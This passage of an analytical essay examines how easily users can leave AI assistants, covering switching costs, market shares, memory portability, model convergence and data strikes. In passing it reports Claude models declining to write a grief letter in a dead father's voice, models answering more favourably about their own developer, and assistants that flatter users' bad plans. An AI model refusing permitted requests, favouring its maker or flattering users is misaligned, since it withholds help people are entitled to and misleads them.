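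Habit discourages switching, because someone who opens the same app every morning rarely compares it with others. Cohen and colleagues report that 43.5% of ChatGPT's monthly app users opened it on an average day in December 2025, compared with 19.5% for Claude and 17% for Gemini. The first assistant a person tries also seems to have an advantage. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed members of technology forums and professional networks in late 2025. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who had used another assistant first rated it 2.82. Awan and colleagues attribute the gap to habit and first impressions. But the second group had only 39 people, and some may have rated ChatGPT poorly because they already preferred another assistant.

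Paid plans tie users down less than one might expect. About a third of ChatGPT's US users have one, and a monthly subscriber who leaves loses at most the rest of the month. When Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users how they would react to a 25% price rise, 20% said they would switch to a competitor and 43% said they would keep their plan. The rest would downgrade or stop using AI tools. (People are usually bolder in answering such questions than in cancelling things.)

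Defaults affect which assistants people encounter. Google builds Gemini into Android phones, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* found that 73% of Android users who used dedicated AI platforms reported using Gemini, against 49% of those with iPhones. PYMNTS attributes this more to placement than to preference. Gemini's low rate of daily use is consistent with that explanation, since putting an assistant on a phone doesn't make using it a habit. A default still makes leaving harder, because the button for the old assistant stays where it was.

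At work, the employer often chooses the AI provider. Microsoft sells its assistant, Copilot, alongside its office software, and a company may have connected it to documents, calendars and internal databases. An employee who objects to Microsoft's conduct can't move those connections to another provider. The company can switch, but it has to rebuild the connections, check the new supplier's security and wait for its Microsoft contract to run out.

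Some people are also attached to the assistant itself. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports that in almost every age group, about a third of users say they use AI for companionship. A rival might offer better conversation, but it wouldn't be the assistant they have confided in. In Hirschman's terms this is loyalty, and a loyal user may complain loudly about a change in an assistant's manner because no other assistant would replace it.

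### How many people use more than one assistant

Economists call regularly using more than one provider of the same kind of service multi-homing. People who multi-home have already done most of the work of switching, since they have an account with a rival and know roughly how good it is. They can switch by sending it more of their questions.

Published estimates of multi-homing, or using more than one AI assistant, run from 14% to 82%. Zou, who works for the marketing company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American AI users in June 2026, weighting the answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but when Zou asked which assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task, only about 43% named more than one. Apptopia's figures, which cover phone apps, are lower. In its *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) brief for February, about 20% of AI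 users had at least two apps. In its July count, which left out people who had tried an app only once or twice, 86% of Americans with a chatbot app used just one. YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival* (2026) is based on purchase receipts.

| Source | People | What counts as using several | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Awan and colleagues | 170 AI users, largely from technology forums, late 2025 | Active use of two or more in six months | 82% |
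| Zou | 1,999 US users, June 2026 | Having tried a second assistant | About 80% |
| Zou | The same | Different main assistants for different tasks | About 43% |
| YipitData | 17,130 US subscribers to Google's paid AI plans, first half of 2026 | Also paying for Claude, ChatGPT or Perplexity | 38% |
| Apptopia | AI app users, early 2026 | Using at least two apps | About 20% |
| Apptopia | US chatbot app users, second quarter of 2026 | Really using at least two apps | 14% |

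These figures mostly disagree because they measure different things. People who answer surveys on technology forums like trying new tools, and over six months even a brief trial may count as use. A count of phone apps misses anyone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Claude in a browser at work. Apptopia used a stricter definition in July, so the drop from 20% to 14% needn't mean that fewer people multi-homed in summer. Some subscribers in YipitData's data may have paid Google in January and Anthropic in June, which is switching rather than multi-homing.

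Zou's 43% is probably the most useful figure for exit, because it covers every device and counts people who already trust a second assistant with a whole category of work. Nearly everyone else also has a good idea of the alternatives. In Zou's sample, 86% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both.

### What market shares say about switching

ChatGPT is the main assistant for 58% of Zou's respondents, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7% and Copilot for 4%. Other measures give very different figures.

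ChatGPT's share of daily US app users fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Apptopia data reported in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). By April 2026 it was 38.1%, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) for May. Sensor Tower, which counts websites as well as apps, found that ChatGPT's share of the world market fell below half for the first time in March 2026. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* gives Sensor Tower's figures for May.

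| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily app users worldwide, December 2025 (Cohen and colleagues) | 78.5% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Daily app users in the US, April 2026 (Apptopia) | 38.1% | About 25% | 13.1% |
| Users of apps and websites worldwide, May 2026 (TechRadar) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Main assistant of US users, June 2026 (Zou) | 58% | 25% | 7% |

ChatGPT looks much stronger when measured by sessions instead of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers six chatbots in September. Many people evidently have a second assistant they seldom open, so a falling share of users may have little to do with where people take most of their questions.

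A service's market share can fall without anyone leaving it. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) gives the number of monthly users behind Sensor Tower's May percentages: more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by its percentage gives a total of about 2.4 billion every time. That total appears to be the sum of each service's users, which counts someone who uses two services twice. If a hundred people all use ChatGPT and fifty of them start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share drops from 100% to 67%, even though all hundred still use it.

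Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared app use in the 30 days before and after 15 major model launches between May 2023 and December 2025. Total daily users rose after every launch, by 13.7% on average, and one company's launch often coincided with growth at its rivals. Over the whole period, ChatGPT's share fell from 89% to 79% while its daily users more than tripled.

The study concludes that launches enlarge the market more than they move users between providers, but acknowledges that it can't establish cause. Some launches came so close together that the study counted the same growth twice. The market was also growing by about 4% in an average month, based on the study's totals. It grew much faster during launch periods, but companies may also choose to release models when interest is already high.

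Users have a harder time putting pressure on a developer by leaving when it is growing. If a company loses a million users and gains two million in the same month, its total still rises. Its own analysts will know how many users left, but investors and journalists may not.

The surge to Claude after OpenAI's Pentagon deal shows how hard it is to separate leaving one provider from joining another. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude. Daniel McCarthy, who co-wrote the launch study, told the Robert H. Smith School of Business that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" immediately afterwards, while Anthropic's rose sharply. Both can be true if new users replaced those who left ChatGPT, or if many people added Claude and kept ChatGPT. Apptopia's March brief attributed most of the surge to Claude's better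 product and advertising, since the app had been climbing since late January.

Over a slightly longer period, ChatGPT does seem to have lost some American users. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* put ChatGPT's share of daily app users at 42% around the end of February. Apptopia's 38.1% for April applies to a market 3.8% larger than in February. These figures imply that ChatGPT's daily US app users fell by roughly 6% over two months. That loss is noticeable but small compared with the 27-point drop in ChatGPT's share between January 2025 and February 2026.

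EMARKETER also reports churn, the share of an app's users who stop using it. Even ChatGPT, which had the lowest rate, lost 25% of its users. Claude and Grok tied for second lowest at 36%, and Claude's rate had fallen by 20 percentage points in seven months. Some of the users who left presumably lost interest in AI or came back later.

### Will memory tie people to one assistant?

The computer scientist Mario Brcic thinks an assistant's memory of its user will discourage users from leaving far more than any of the older obstacles to switching. In *The Memory Wars* (2025), he argues that an assistant becomes more than proportionally useful as it learns about someone, so that leaving it would eventually feel like "a cognitive amputation". For complex tasks, he already preferred the assistant that knew him best. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, add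 that the company can search the whole history of the relationship while the user has forgotten most of it. A user who can't reconstruct that history alone depends on the company for it.

These are plausible arguments, but neither paper measures anything. The obvious test is to measure how long people take to do as well on a new platform as they did on the old one, which Brcic leaves for future work.

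Awan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their survey. They call switching costs negligible because users can open another browser tab. But they didn't measure those costs either, and opening a tab shows only how easy it is to add a second assistant. Giving up the first may be harder, since someone who uses three assistants can still find one of them painful to lose.

AI developers have an interest in making it easy for their rivals' users to switch to them. Anthropic, for example, offers a prompt that users can paste into another company's assistant to get a list of what it remembers about them, which they can then give to Claude. To move a single project, users can ask the old assistant to write a handoff document covering the goal, the decisions so far and what remains to be done. Either method takes a few minutes, but both depend on the old assistant to produce a full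 and accurate account. A list of facts may also leave out tastes that the assistant had picked up on without writing them down.

There is some evidence on how much a summary can preserve. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions about legal contracts after altering parts of the text. Compressing the irrelevant passages hardly changed the quality of the answers, but replacing the passage that contained the answer with a summary made them much worse. In transcripts of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, deleting a single early observation cut the success rate from 100% to almost nothing. The transcripts were artificial, so the effect may be smaller in real projects. Still, the usefulness of a handoff document depends on how well its author guesses what will matter later.

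Agents may be able to read the raw records instead of the summary. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* that people have long been able to download their data from Google or Amazon, but could do little with gigabytes of machine-readable files. In their experiment, 15 people gave such files to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code, which then guessed what they would buy next on Amazon. Its top five guesses included a real purchase in 86.6% of cases with Amazon's data alone, and in 90.0% with Google's data added.

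The improvement is small, and nobody in the experiment was switching chatbots. But the agent used two companies' exports without anyone converting them to a common format, and that conversion used to be a large part of the work of switching. If agents keep improving at this, memory will keep people from switching mainly when the old provider won't release it, or when they value the relationship more than the information.

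### The price of moving a long history

Developers who build on AI models usually reach them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. They pay by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. A long conversation gets expensive because the program resends the whole history with each new question. Providers therefore cache the history, which means they keep the results of processing it for a while and charge much less when the same text comes back. A developer who switches providers mid-conversation loses that discount on the first request, because the new provider has not cached the history.

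In November 2026 Lu and colleagues published a measurement of how caching affects the cost of switching. They sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had already cached them and to a Qwen model that hadn't, 20 times at each of three lengths. The new provider charged about 13 times as much as the old one at 10,000 tokens, 25 times as much at 100,000, and 26 times as much at 200,000.

Most of this gap comes from the old provider's discount for cached text. The Qwen model also split the same text into about 1.4 times as many tokens, so there were more tokens to pay for. Lu and colleagues found that the new provider was 44% to 47% cheaper than the old provider's price for uncached text. Someone who returns to an old project after the cache has expired therefore would not pay more by moving it.

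The amounts are also tiny. At the Qwen model's list price, sending the longest of these histories costs about three US cents, and the new provider can then cache it too. Even with a model fifty times as expensive, the move would cost less than $2. The cost matters only to a company that moves a very large number of live conversations or repeatedly switches back and forth. Speed could matter more. With the longest history, the Qwen model took 71 seconds to begin its first answer, while DeepSeek's model took 1.5 seconds with the history cached. But much of that delay didn't come from switching, since the Qwen model still took 41 seconds once it had cached the text.

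Lu and colleagues suggest a rule under which a provider would charge new customers less for the older parts of the history they bring with them. No provider offers this, and one that did would need to be able to verify how old those parts were.

### Legal rights to take data along

In the European Union, Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company, in a machine-readable format, and pass it to another company. European data protection authorities have interpreted "provided" data to include records of what a person did on a service, but not what the company inferred from those records. A chatbot user can therefore probably obtain their conversations, but perhaps not the profile that the assistant built from them, which may be the hardest part to replace.

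The Data Act, a newer law, has applied since September 2025 and extends portability to data from connected devices. It also requires cloud providers to help business customers switch providers, and from January 2027 it bans them from charging for the switch. Brcic wants lawmakers to go further and make AI companies hand over an assistant's entire memory. Wang and colleagues warn that platforms have the motive and the resources to do the bare minimum when a law makes them share data.

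Phone numbers are the usual example of portability that worked. Before the rules changed, people who switched networks had to give everyone a new number. *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Sean Lyons, 2006) compared mobile markets across countries. It found that portability increased switching and lowered prices where the transfer took less than five days, but found no such effect where it took longer. *Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?* (Brian Viard, 2007) studied American toll-free numbers, which became portable in 1993. It found that phone companies cut their margins once businesses could keep their numbers. This also benefited customers who never switched.

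Article 20 has a much weaker record. For *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* (2019), Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson requested their own data from companies 230 times. They received files in many different formats, not all of which met the law's requirements. There is little sign that the right has led many people to change online services.

An assistant's memory is harder to move than a phone number, which is short and works the same way on the new network. The memory has no standard form, and the new provider's model may not use it as well. A right to portability for AI would probably need a common format and a deadline of minutes for the transfer. It would not address habits, defaults or a company's internal software connections, which also make switching harder. If Awan and colleagues are right that most users can already leave easily, such a right might change little.

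### Companies, coders and consumers

Companies have the highest switching costs but also the most reason to plan for them. Brcic compares AI memory to Salesforce, the customer-records system that many firms hesitate to leave because they would have to move their data, reconnect other software and retrain staff. A business that builds on an AI model also has to rewrite its instructions and retest everything when it changes models. Large buyers can limit these costs by using several suppliers from the start. Awan and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which most organisations were already running several models at once. Cohen and colleagues recommend the same until the market settles.

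When a company does leave, it may take thousands of users with it, so its threat to leave carries more weight than any individual's. Its employees are in a much weaker position because they can't cancel a plan their employer supplies. In Zou's survey, employers and schools supply 72% of Copilot's paid plans, compared with 21% of ChatGPT's. Copilot users on these plans who object to how Microsoft behaves have to persuade their employer or school to cancel.

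Software developers can probably switch most easily. Their work is in ordinary files that any assistant can read, often including a page of instructions for the assistant, and some coding tools let them choose a different company's model from a menu. They also have a good idea of *q*, since they can see whether the code runs. In Zou's survey, Claude is the main assistant for 33% of coding, close behind ChatGPT at 39%, although it has only 7% of users overall. People who mainly use Claude are also the most likely to give different tasks to different assistants (51%, compared with 38% of those who mainly use Gemini). A coder who dislikes an AI company's conduct can therefore leave with little disruption, but will notice any drop in quality within hours and may move back.

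Most consumers pay nothing, have no contract and could install another app in a minute. The main obstacles to switching are memory, habit and the effort of caring. People who mainly use Gemini rated switching costs at only 2.9 on a five-point scale of reasons for staying, the lowest score for any major assistant, so they don't appear to be stuck. Yet they were the least likely to divide their tasks among assistants. Apptopia says most people use a single app because the models are very similar and competitors quickly copy any improvement. If so, *d* and *q* are both close to zero for most people, and even a very small *s* is enough to keep them where they are.

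## Whether rival AI models differ enough to make leaving count

Most people use a single chatbot app, which Apptopia attributed to the models being very similar. If they are similar in behaviour as well as quality, a dissatisfied user has nowhere better to go. In the leaving condition, *w* · *d* + *q* > *s*, similarity affects both *d*, how far a rival differs on the disputed behaviour, and *q*, the rival's advantage in general quality.

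Models can become similar in general ability, in their outputs and errors, or in their rules of conduct, and these don't always go together. Two assistants may answer tax questions equally well and make the same mistakes, yet respond differently to someone who wants help hiding income.

### Why rival models grow alike

AI models converge in general ability partly because their developers learn from the same material. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that initial training gives no developer a lasting lead, since most of the text comes from the public internet and the main ways of saving computing power are published. Developers also test their models on the same benchmarks, so each can see where it has fallen behind.

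Models learn the same stock phrases and errors from the shared text, which helps explain why their outputs converge. Many models have also learned from text that other models wrote, either because a developer deliberately trained on a rival's answers or because the web is full of such text. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a possible cause of the similarity it found, but companies keep the details of their training secret. Developers also train models towards the answers that human raters prefer, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that this could give rival models the same habits of helpfulness.

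A model's conduct depends more on what its developer decides. Even so, developers sell to many of the same businesses, must obey the same laws wherever they operate, and read each other's rules. In January 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, reviewed Anthropic's constitution in *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*. Barak liked its focus on preventing people from using AI to take over, but would rather tell models which rules to follow than ask them to make their own.

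Rival models can also become alike because the threat of exit worked. One developer may drop an unpopular practice, for example, and its rivals may follow to keep their customers.

### How much ability and errors have converged

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) suggests that users can gain little ability by switching models. On a mix of standard tests, the best of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 92.3% of questions correctly. Someone who always knew which of the 15 to ask would have reached 96.7%. Chen also built programs to choose a model for each question, but none did meaningfully better than asking the best one every time. On a harder test, perfect choices would have raised the score from 85% to 97%, so the models are less interchangeable on difficult questions.

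Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

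Any group of test-takers would share some wrong answers, because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the rest. But Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So the best models, which are the ones most people would consider switching to, are probably among the most alike.

Chen's newer data point the same way. Error correlation is 0 when two models fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions. On the mix of standard tests it averaged 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families, so moving to another company gives a user only slightly more independence. Chen then gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 wrong. (Seventeen is a small number, and a few of those problems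 may have had faulty answer keys.)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports even higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The forecasting result is weaker evidence that the models are alike than it seems, because careful human forecasters working separately would also have highly correlated errors. They would all guess too low whenever something unlikely happened.

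### Do all chatbots write the same thing?

Many requests have no correct answer, and Jiang and colleagues directly measured how similarly models respond to them. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared these lists, with identical answers scoring 1. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases.

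Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to different requests are a poor comparison, since almost any two answers to the same request share a topic and vocabulary. In the original study's data, they found that even answers expressing clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity score of about 0.7. Some convergence remained after this correction, with pairs from the original study scoring above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

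We also need to know how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5% of time metaphors from 15 newer models involved a river, but humans have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but gave up because they suspected AI had written most of them. However, Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett that compared people and models on creative tasks and found the models' answers much more alike. The convergence is therefore probably real, but smaller than the first measurements implied.

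Someone bored with one assistant's writing may not need to leave it. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write like a poet known for startling imagery, the answers became much more varied by several measures, though they didn't clearly contain more ideas.

### Where models still behave differently

The differences in conduct are much larger, at least on requests that put two reasonable values in conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 such requests. In one, a manager asks for a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and an AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models disagreed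 significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most of the models diverged in over 70,000.

In another request, someone grieving on their late father's birthday asked for a letter in his voice. Three Claude models offered sympathy but declined to write as the father, while most of the other models responded very differently. A user who wanted that letter could have got it by switching to another model.

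Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to divide the models, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users would notice a difference. After removing near-duplicates, they found 43,960 requests on which the twelve models strongly disagreed, and 26,295 on which OpenAI's own five did, so users can sometimes get a different response without switching company. But they also found consistent differences between companies. Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models on efficiency.

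Those models are now old, but more recent ones still differ. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, varying the company named in the question. Claude models answered more favorably about their own company than about others, GPT models were neutral, and Gemini models were somewhat biased against Google. Measuring these differences took 21,000 answers per model, so ordinary users would have little chance of noticing them and leaving because of them, even if they would mind a great deal.

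The behaviour documents are easier to compare, but readers disagree about whether they are becoming more alike. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), described OpenAI's October revision as echoing Anthropic's use of a written constitution to guide its models. Mowshowitz, who went through the changes line by line, thought the contrast had, if anything, widened. OpenAI still mostly sets rules for action, while Anthropic's document emphasises character and virtue, and OpenAI had just dropped its separate sections on loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI had also said in March that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

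Both readings can be right, since two companies can adopt the same kind of document but put different instructions in it. The two documents would probably lead to much the same answer for most everyday requests. They differ more on how far a model should rely on its own moral judgement, which few users test.

These differences matter more as models get better at following their documents, because a user who prefers one company's document is more likely to get a model that fits it. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* tested seven models in scenarios designed to provoke violations of each document. Claude Sonnet 4 violated Anthropic's constitution in 15.0% of tests, and the later Sonnet 4.6 in 2.0%. The violation rate for OpenAI's Model Spec fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2.

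### Two markets, one dissatisfied user

Suppose a user is tired of an assistant that praises every bad business plan, and would pay $1 a month for each point of improvement on a scale from 0 to 10. Switching costs $30 in time and trouble, and the user expects to need an assistant for another year.

| Rival | Better conduct over a year (*w* · *d*) | Quality over a year (*q*) | Total gain | Switching cost (*s*) | Decision |
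| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less able, 4 points better on conduct | $48 | −$60 | −$12 | $30 | Stay |
| Equally able, 4 points better on conduct | $48 | $0 | $48 | $30 | Leave |
| Equally able, half a point better on conduct | $6 | $0 | $6 | $30 | Stay |

In the first row, the user puts up with the flattery because the rival is worse at everything else. Once the rival catches up in ability, the flattery is enough to make the user leave. So exit becomes stronger as models converge in ability, provided they still behave differently. A developer with no lead in quality has to worry more about how its model behaves.

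When the models' conduct converges too, the user stays, and the developer has no reason to fix the flattery. A user who cared more than five times as much about flattery would still leave over a half-point difference. But if the models flattered users equally (*d* = 0), a user would gain nothing by switching, however much they cared (*w*).

Some people would leave anyway, out of anger or in the hope that another company is better. But as Hirschman pointed out, such moves among equally unsatisfactory companies can cancel out.

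### Open-weight models as a way out

If the large companies' products are too alike, a user can try an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Grogan points out that a vendor can't take back weights that somebody already holds. The argument is mainly about governments, but it applies to individuals too. The developer can't retire the user's copy, add advertising to it or change its manner, and a skilled user can retrain it to behave differently.

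Grogan also thinks, probably too generously, that open-weight models had caught up with commercial ones for most tasks by early 2026. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, judged a few months earlier that closed models still set the upper limit on performance and reliability. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, leading closed models were more accurate judges than open-weight ones on a general test, but lost most of that lead on a test about safety. The gap may hardly matter to someone who mostly wants help with emails.

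The best open-weight models won't run on an ordinary computer. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take up 671 gigabytes of memory, while a typical laptop has 16 or 32. Running it privately would take about nine data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs only about 4 gigabytes and will run on the laptop, but it is much less capable. Free software makes a small model fairly easy to install, though the user still has to choose one that fits the machine and may have to set up web search and memory separately.

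Most people who want a large open-weight model therefore pay a company to run it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that by late 2025 open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The share among ordinary chatbot users is probably far lower, because OpenRouter mainly attracts people who like to choose between models.

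Users who rent depend again on a company that can raise its prices or shut down. But several companies can run the same weights, so users can change supplier and keep the model. ChatGPT and Claude don't offer this kind of exit.

Open-weight models may also provide a more independent second opinion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading closed models correlated at 0.07 with those of open-weight judges, compared with 0.42 between closed models from different companies. This may be partly because the open-weight judges were less accurate and made mistakes the closed models didn't. If Kim and colleagues are right that more accurate models share more errors, this independence will shrink as open-weight models improve.

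Open-weight models are probably most useful as an alternative for users who object to refusals, since those users can pick or retrain a model that refuses less. They are less useful to someone who wants the industry to be more careful. That person can stop paying a closed developer, but the developers of open-weight models are also trying to build more capable models.

### The race to build stronger models

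For someone who objects to the AI race itself, *d* is close to zero whichever large developer they choose. They can only leave by giving up AI altogether, as Gary Marcus's proposed boycott would require, so *q* is the whole value of the service. If an assistant is worth $50 a month to this person, they lose $600 of value by going without it for a year, and their absence will hardly slow any developer.

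Exit can even make the race worse. Suppose one developer paused for six months while its rivals carried on. Its models would fall behind, and users with no opinion about the race would start to leave because *q* now favoured the rivals. The developer would lose customers to its rivals for doing what the protesters wanted.

Anthropic gained users after refusing the Pentagon's terms. Customers could reward the refusal without accepting a worse product, because it didn't make Claude any worse at writing code or answering questions. If a developer paused development for a long time, customers would have to accept a weaker product to support it. Some might, but the developer would need many of them to do so for as long as the pause lasted. A law that binds every developer would avoid this problem, because no rival could take customers from a company that slowed down.

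### People who were never customers

A job applicant doesn't choose which model an employer uses to screen résumés, and has no subscription to cancel. The applicant can apply elsewhere, but this helps only if other employers' models give different results.

Kim and colleagues tested how much models differ in screening job applicants, using 20 models, 60 real résumés and 30 job descriptions. They simulated a market in which each employer picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that it rated highest. If 20 employers made unrelated choices, an applicant would have a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of getting no interviews. In the simulation, around 20% of applicants got none. That share would have been 75% if every employer had used the same model for the same job. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants without an interview, but independent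 judgements would have reduced it much further.

Some of the rejected résumés presumably suited the job badly, and sensible human recruiters would have turned them down too. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of the researchers, have argued in earlier theoretical work that identical screening can benefit applicants on average, because those who receive several offers can choose the job they like best. Applicants who receive no offers don't share in that benefit.

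The employer could switch to another model, but it has little reason to, because the tool saves time and a wrong rejection mostly harms the applicant. Even if it switched, the new model might reject many of the same people. The neighbours of a data centre are in a similar position, since the noise doesn't depend on which chatbot they use.

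## Withholding data from AI developers

Anyone who has kept a blog, reviewed a restaurant online or answered a question on a forum has probably written training data that AI developers need, even if they have never used a chatbot. Developers also license archives of news, books and forum posts, and collect conversations and ratings from their own users. Each kind of data can be withheld, but often not by the person who wrote it.

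| Data | Ways to withhold it | Who can use them | What the developer may still have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public web pages | Crawler rules, blocking by a hosting service, a paywall | The site's operator | Older copies, and copies on other sites |
| Archives of news, books and images | Refusing a licence, suing | The owner of the rights, often a publisher | Quotations, summaries and pirated copies |
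| Posts on a platform | Deleting posts, turning away crawlers, refusing a licence | Authors can delete their own posts; the platform decides the rest | Whatever it collected or licensed earlier |
| Conversations with a chatbot | An account setting, temporary chats, a deletion request | The user, or the employer on a work account | Models that have already learned from them |
| Ratings of answers | Not giving any | The user | Other signs of approval, such as whether the user asks again |

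A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Website operators can list the crawlers they don't want in a text file called robots.txt, a convention that dates from 1994. The large developers use separate names for crawlers that gather training data, crawlers that index pages for search, and programs that fetch a page because a user asked about it. A site can therefore disallow GPTBot, which gathers training data for OpenAI, and still appear in ChatGPT's search results. But crawlers can ignore robots.txt. To enforce it, a site needs a login, a paywall or a service such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors and can block crawlers.

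### Data as leverage

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes how people could use a company's dependence on their data to change its conduct. In a data strike, people together withhold or delete data the company uses to train or run its systems. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor whose practices they prefer. People could also deliberately degrade the data a company collects, but this is deceptive, may be illegal, can harm other users, and achieves no more than a strike once the company finds and deletes the bad data.

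People give up less in a data strike than in a boycott. Someone can keep shopping at Amazon without writing reviews, or keep using a website while blocking its trackers. Contributing data to a rival is easier still, because nobody has to stop doing anything.

Leaving a service doesn't necessarily withdraw the data it already holds. Vincent and colleagues cite research on people who left the dating app Grindr, most of whom deleted the app without trying to close their accounts or remove their personal data. The same is probably true of many people who uninstalled ChatGPT in February 2026.

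Even a formal deletion request may change little, since the company can erase the records and keep a model that learned from them. In 2021, however, the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would presumably fight such an order much harder.

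### Why a small strike hardly affects a model

A developer that can't get permission to use a source can do without it, find a substitute, or take the data anyway. The most it should pay for permission is therefore

min(*v*, *p*, *u*)

where *v* is what the source adds to the value of its products, *p* is the cost of a substitute, and *u* is the expected cost of unauthorised use, including technical trouble, lawsuits and bad press. Suppose an archive would add $10 million of value, the developer could commission similar material for $4 million, and taking the archive without permission carries a one-in-ten risk of a $100 million judgment. The archive's owner can't get more than $4 million. The same limit applies if the owner wants a change in conduct instead of money.

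For most individual sources *v* is tiny. Researchers usually find that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data, so each new document helps less than the one before. Suppose error is proportional to *D*⁻⁰·¹, where *D* is the amount of data. This exponent is illustrative, but it is close to the 0.095 that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated for language models in 2020. Losing a random fraction *x* of the data then multiplies error by (1 − *x*)⁻⁰·¹.

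| Share of data withdrawn at random | Rise in error |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 25.9% |

To raise error by 10%, strikers would have to withdraw about 61% of everything.

Withdrawing a scarce source can make a model worse on the subject that source covers. Suppose the developer has 10 trillion tokens of text, including 10 million about Scottish crofting law, and a single legal archive supplied 9 million of those. If the archive withdraws its text, the developer loses less than a millionth of its data, and no general test would detect the change. But only a tenth of the text on crofting law is left, and if the formula also holds within that subject, error there rises by 26%. The real rise would probably be smaller, because a model can learn a good deal about crofting from other land law. The developer also may not mind much unless some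 of its customers are crofters.

The same curve makes helping a small rival more effective than striking against a large company. Suppose the large company has 100 units of data and the rival has one. If a tenth of the large company's data also goes to the rival, the rival has 11 units and its error falls by 21%. That closes more than half the gap between them, even though the large company has lost no data. On real data the effect can be larger. Vincent and colleagues report that about 20% of a system's users could bring a competitor to around 80% of the best possible performance. The competitor would still need money, computing power and customers willing to switch.

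### What simulated strikes did to film recommendations

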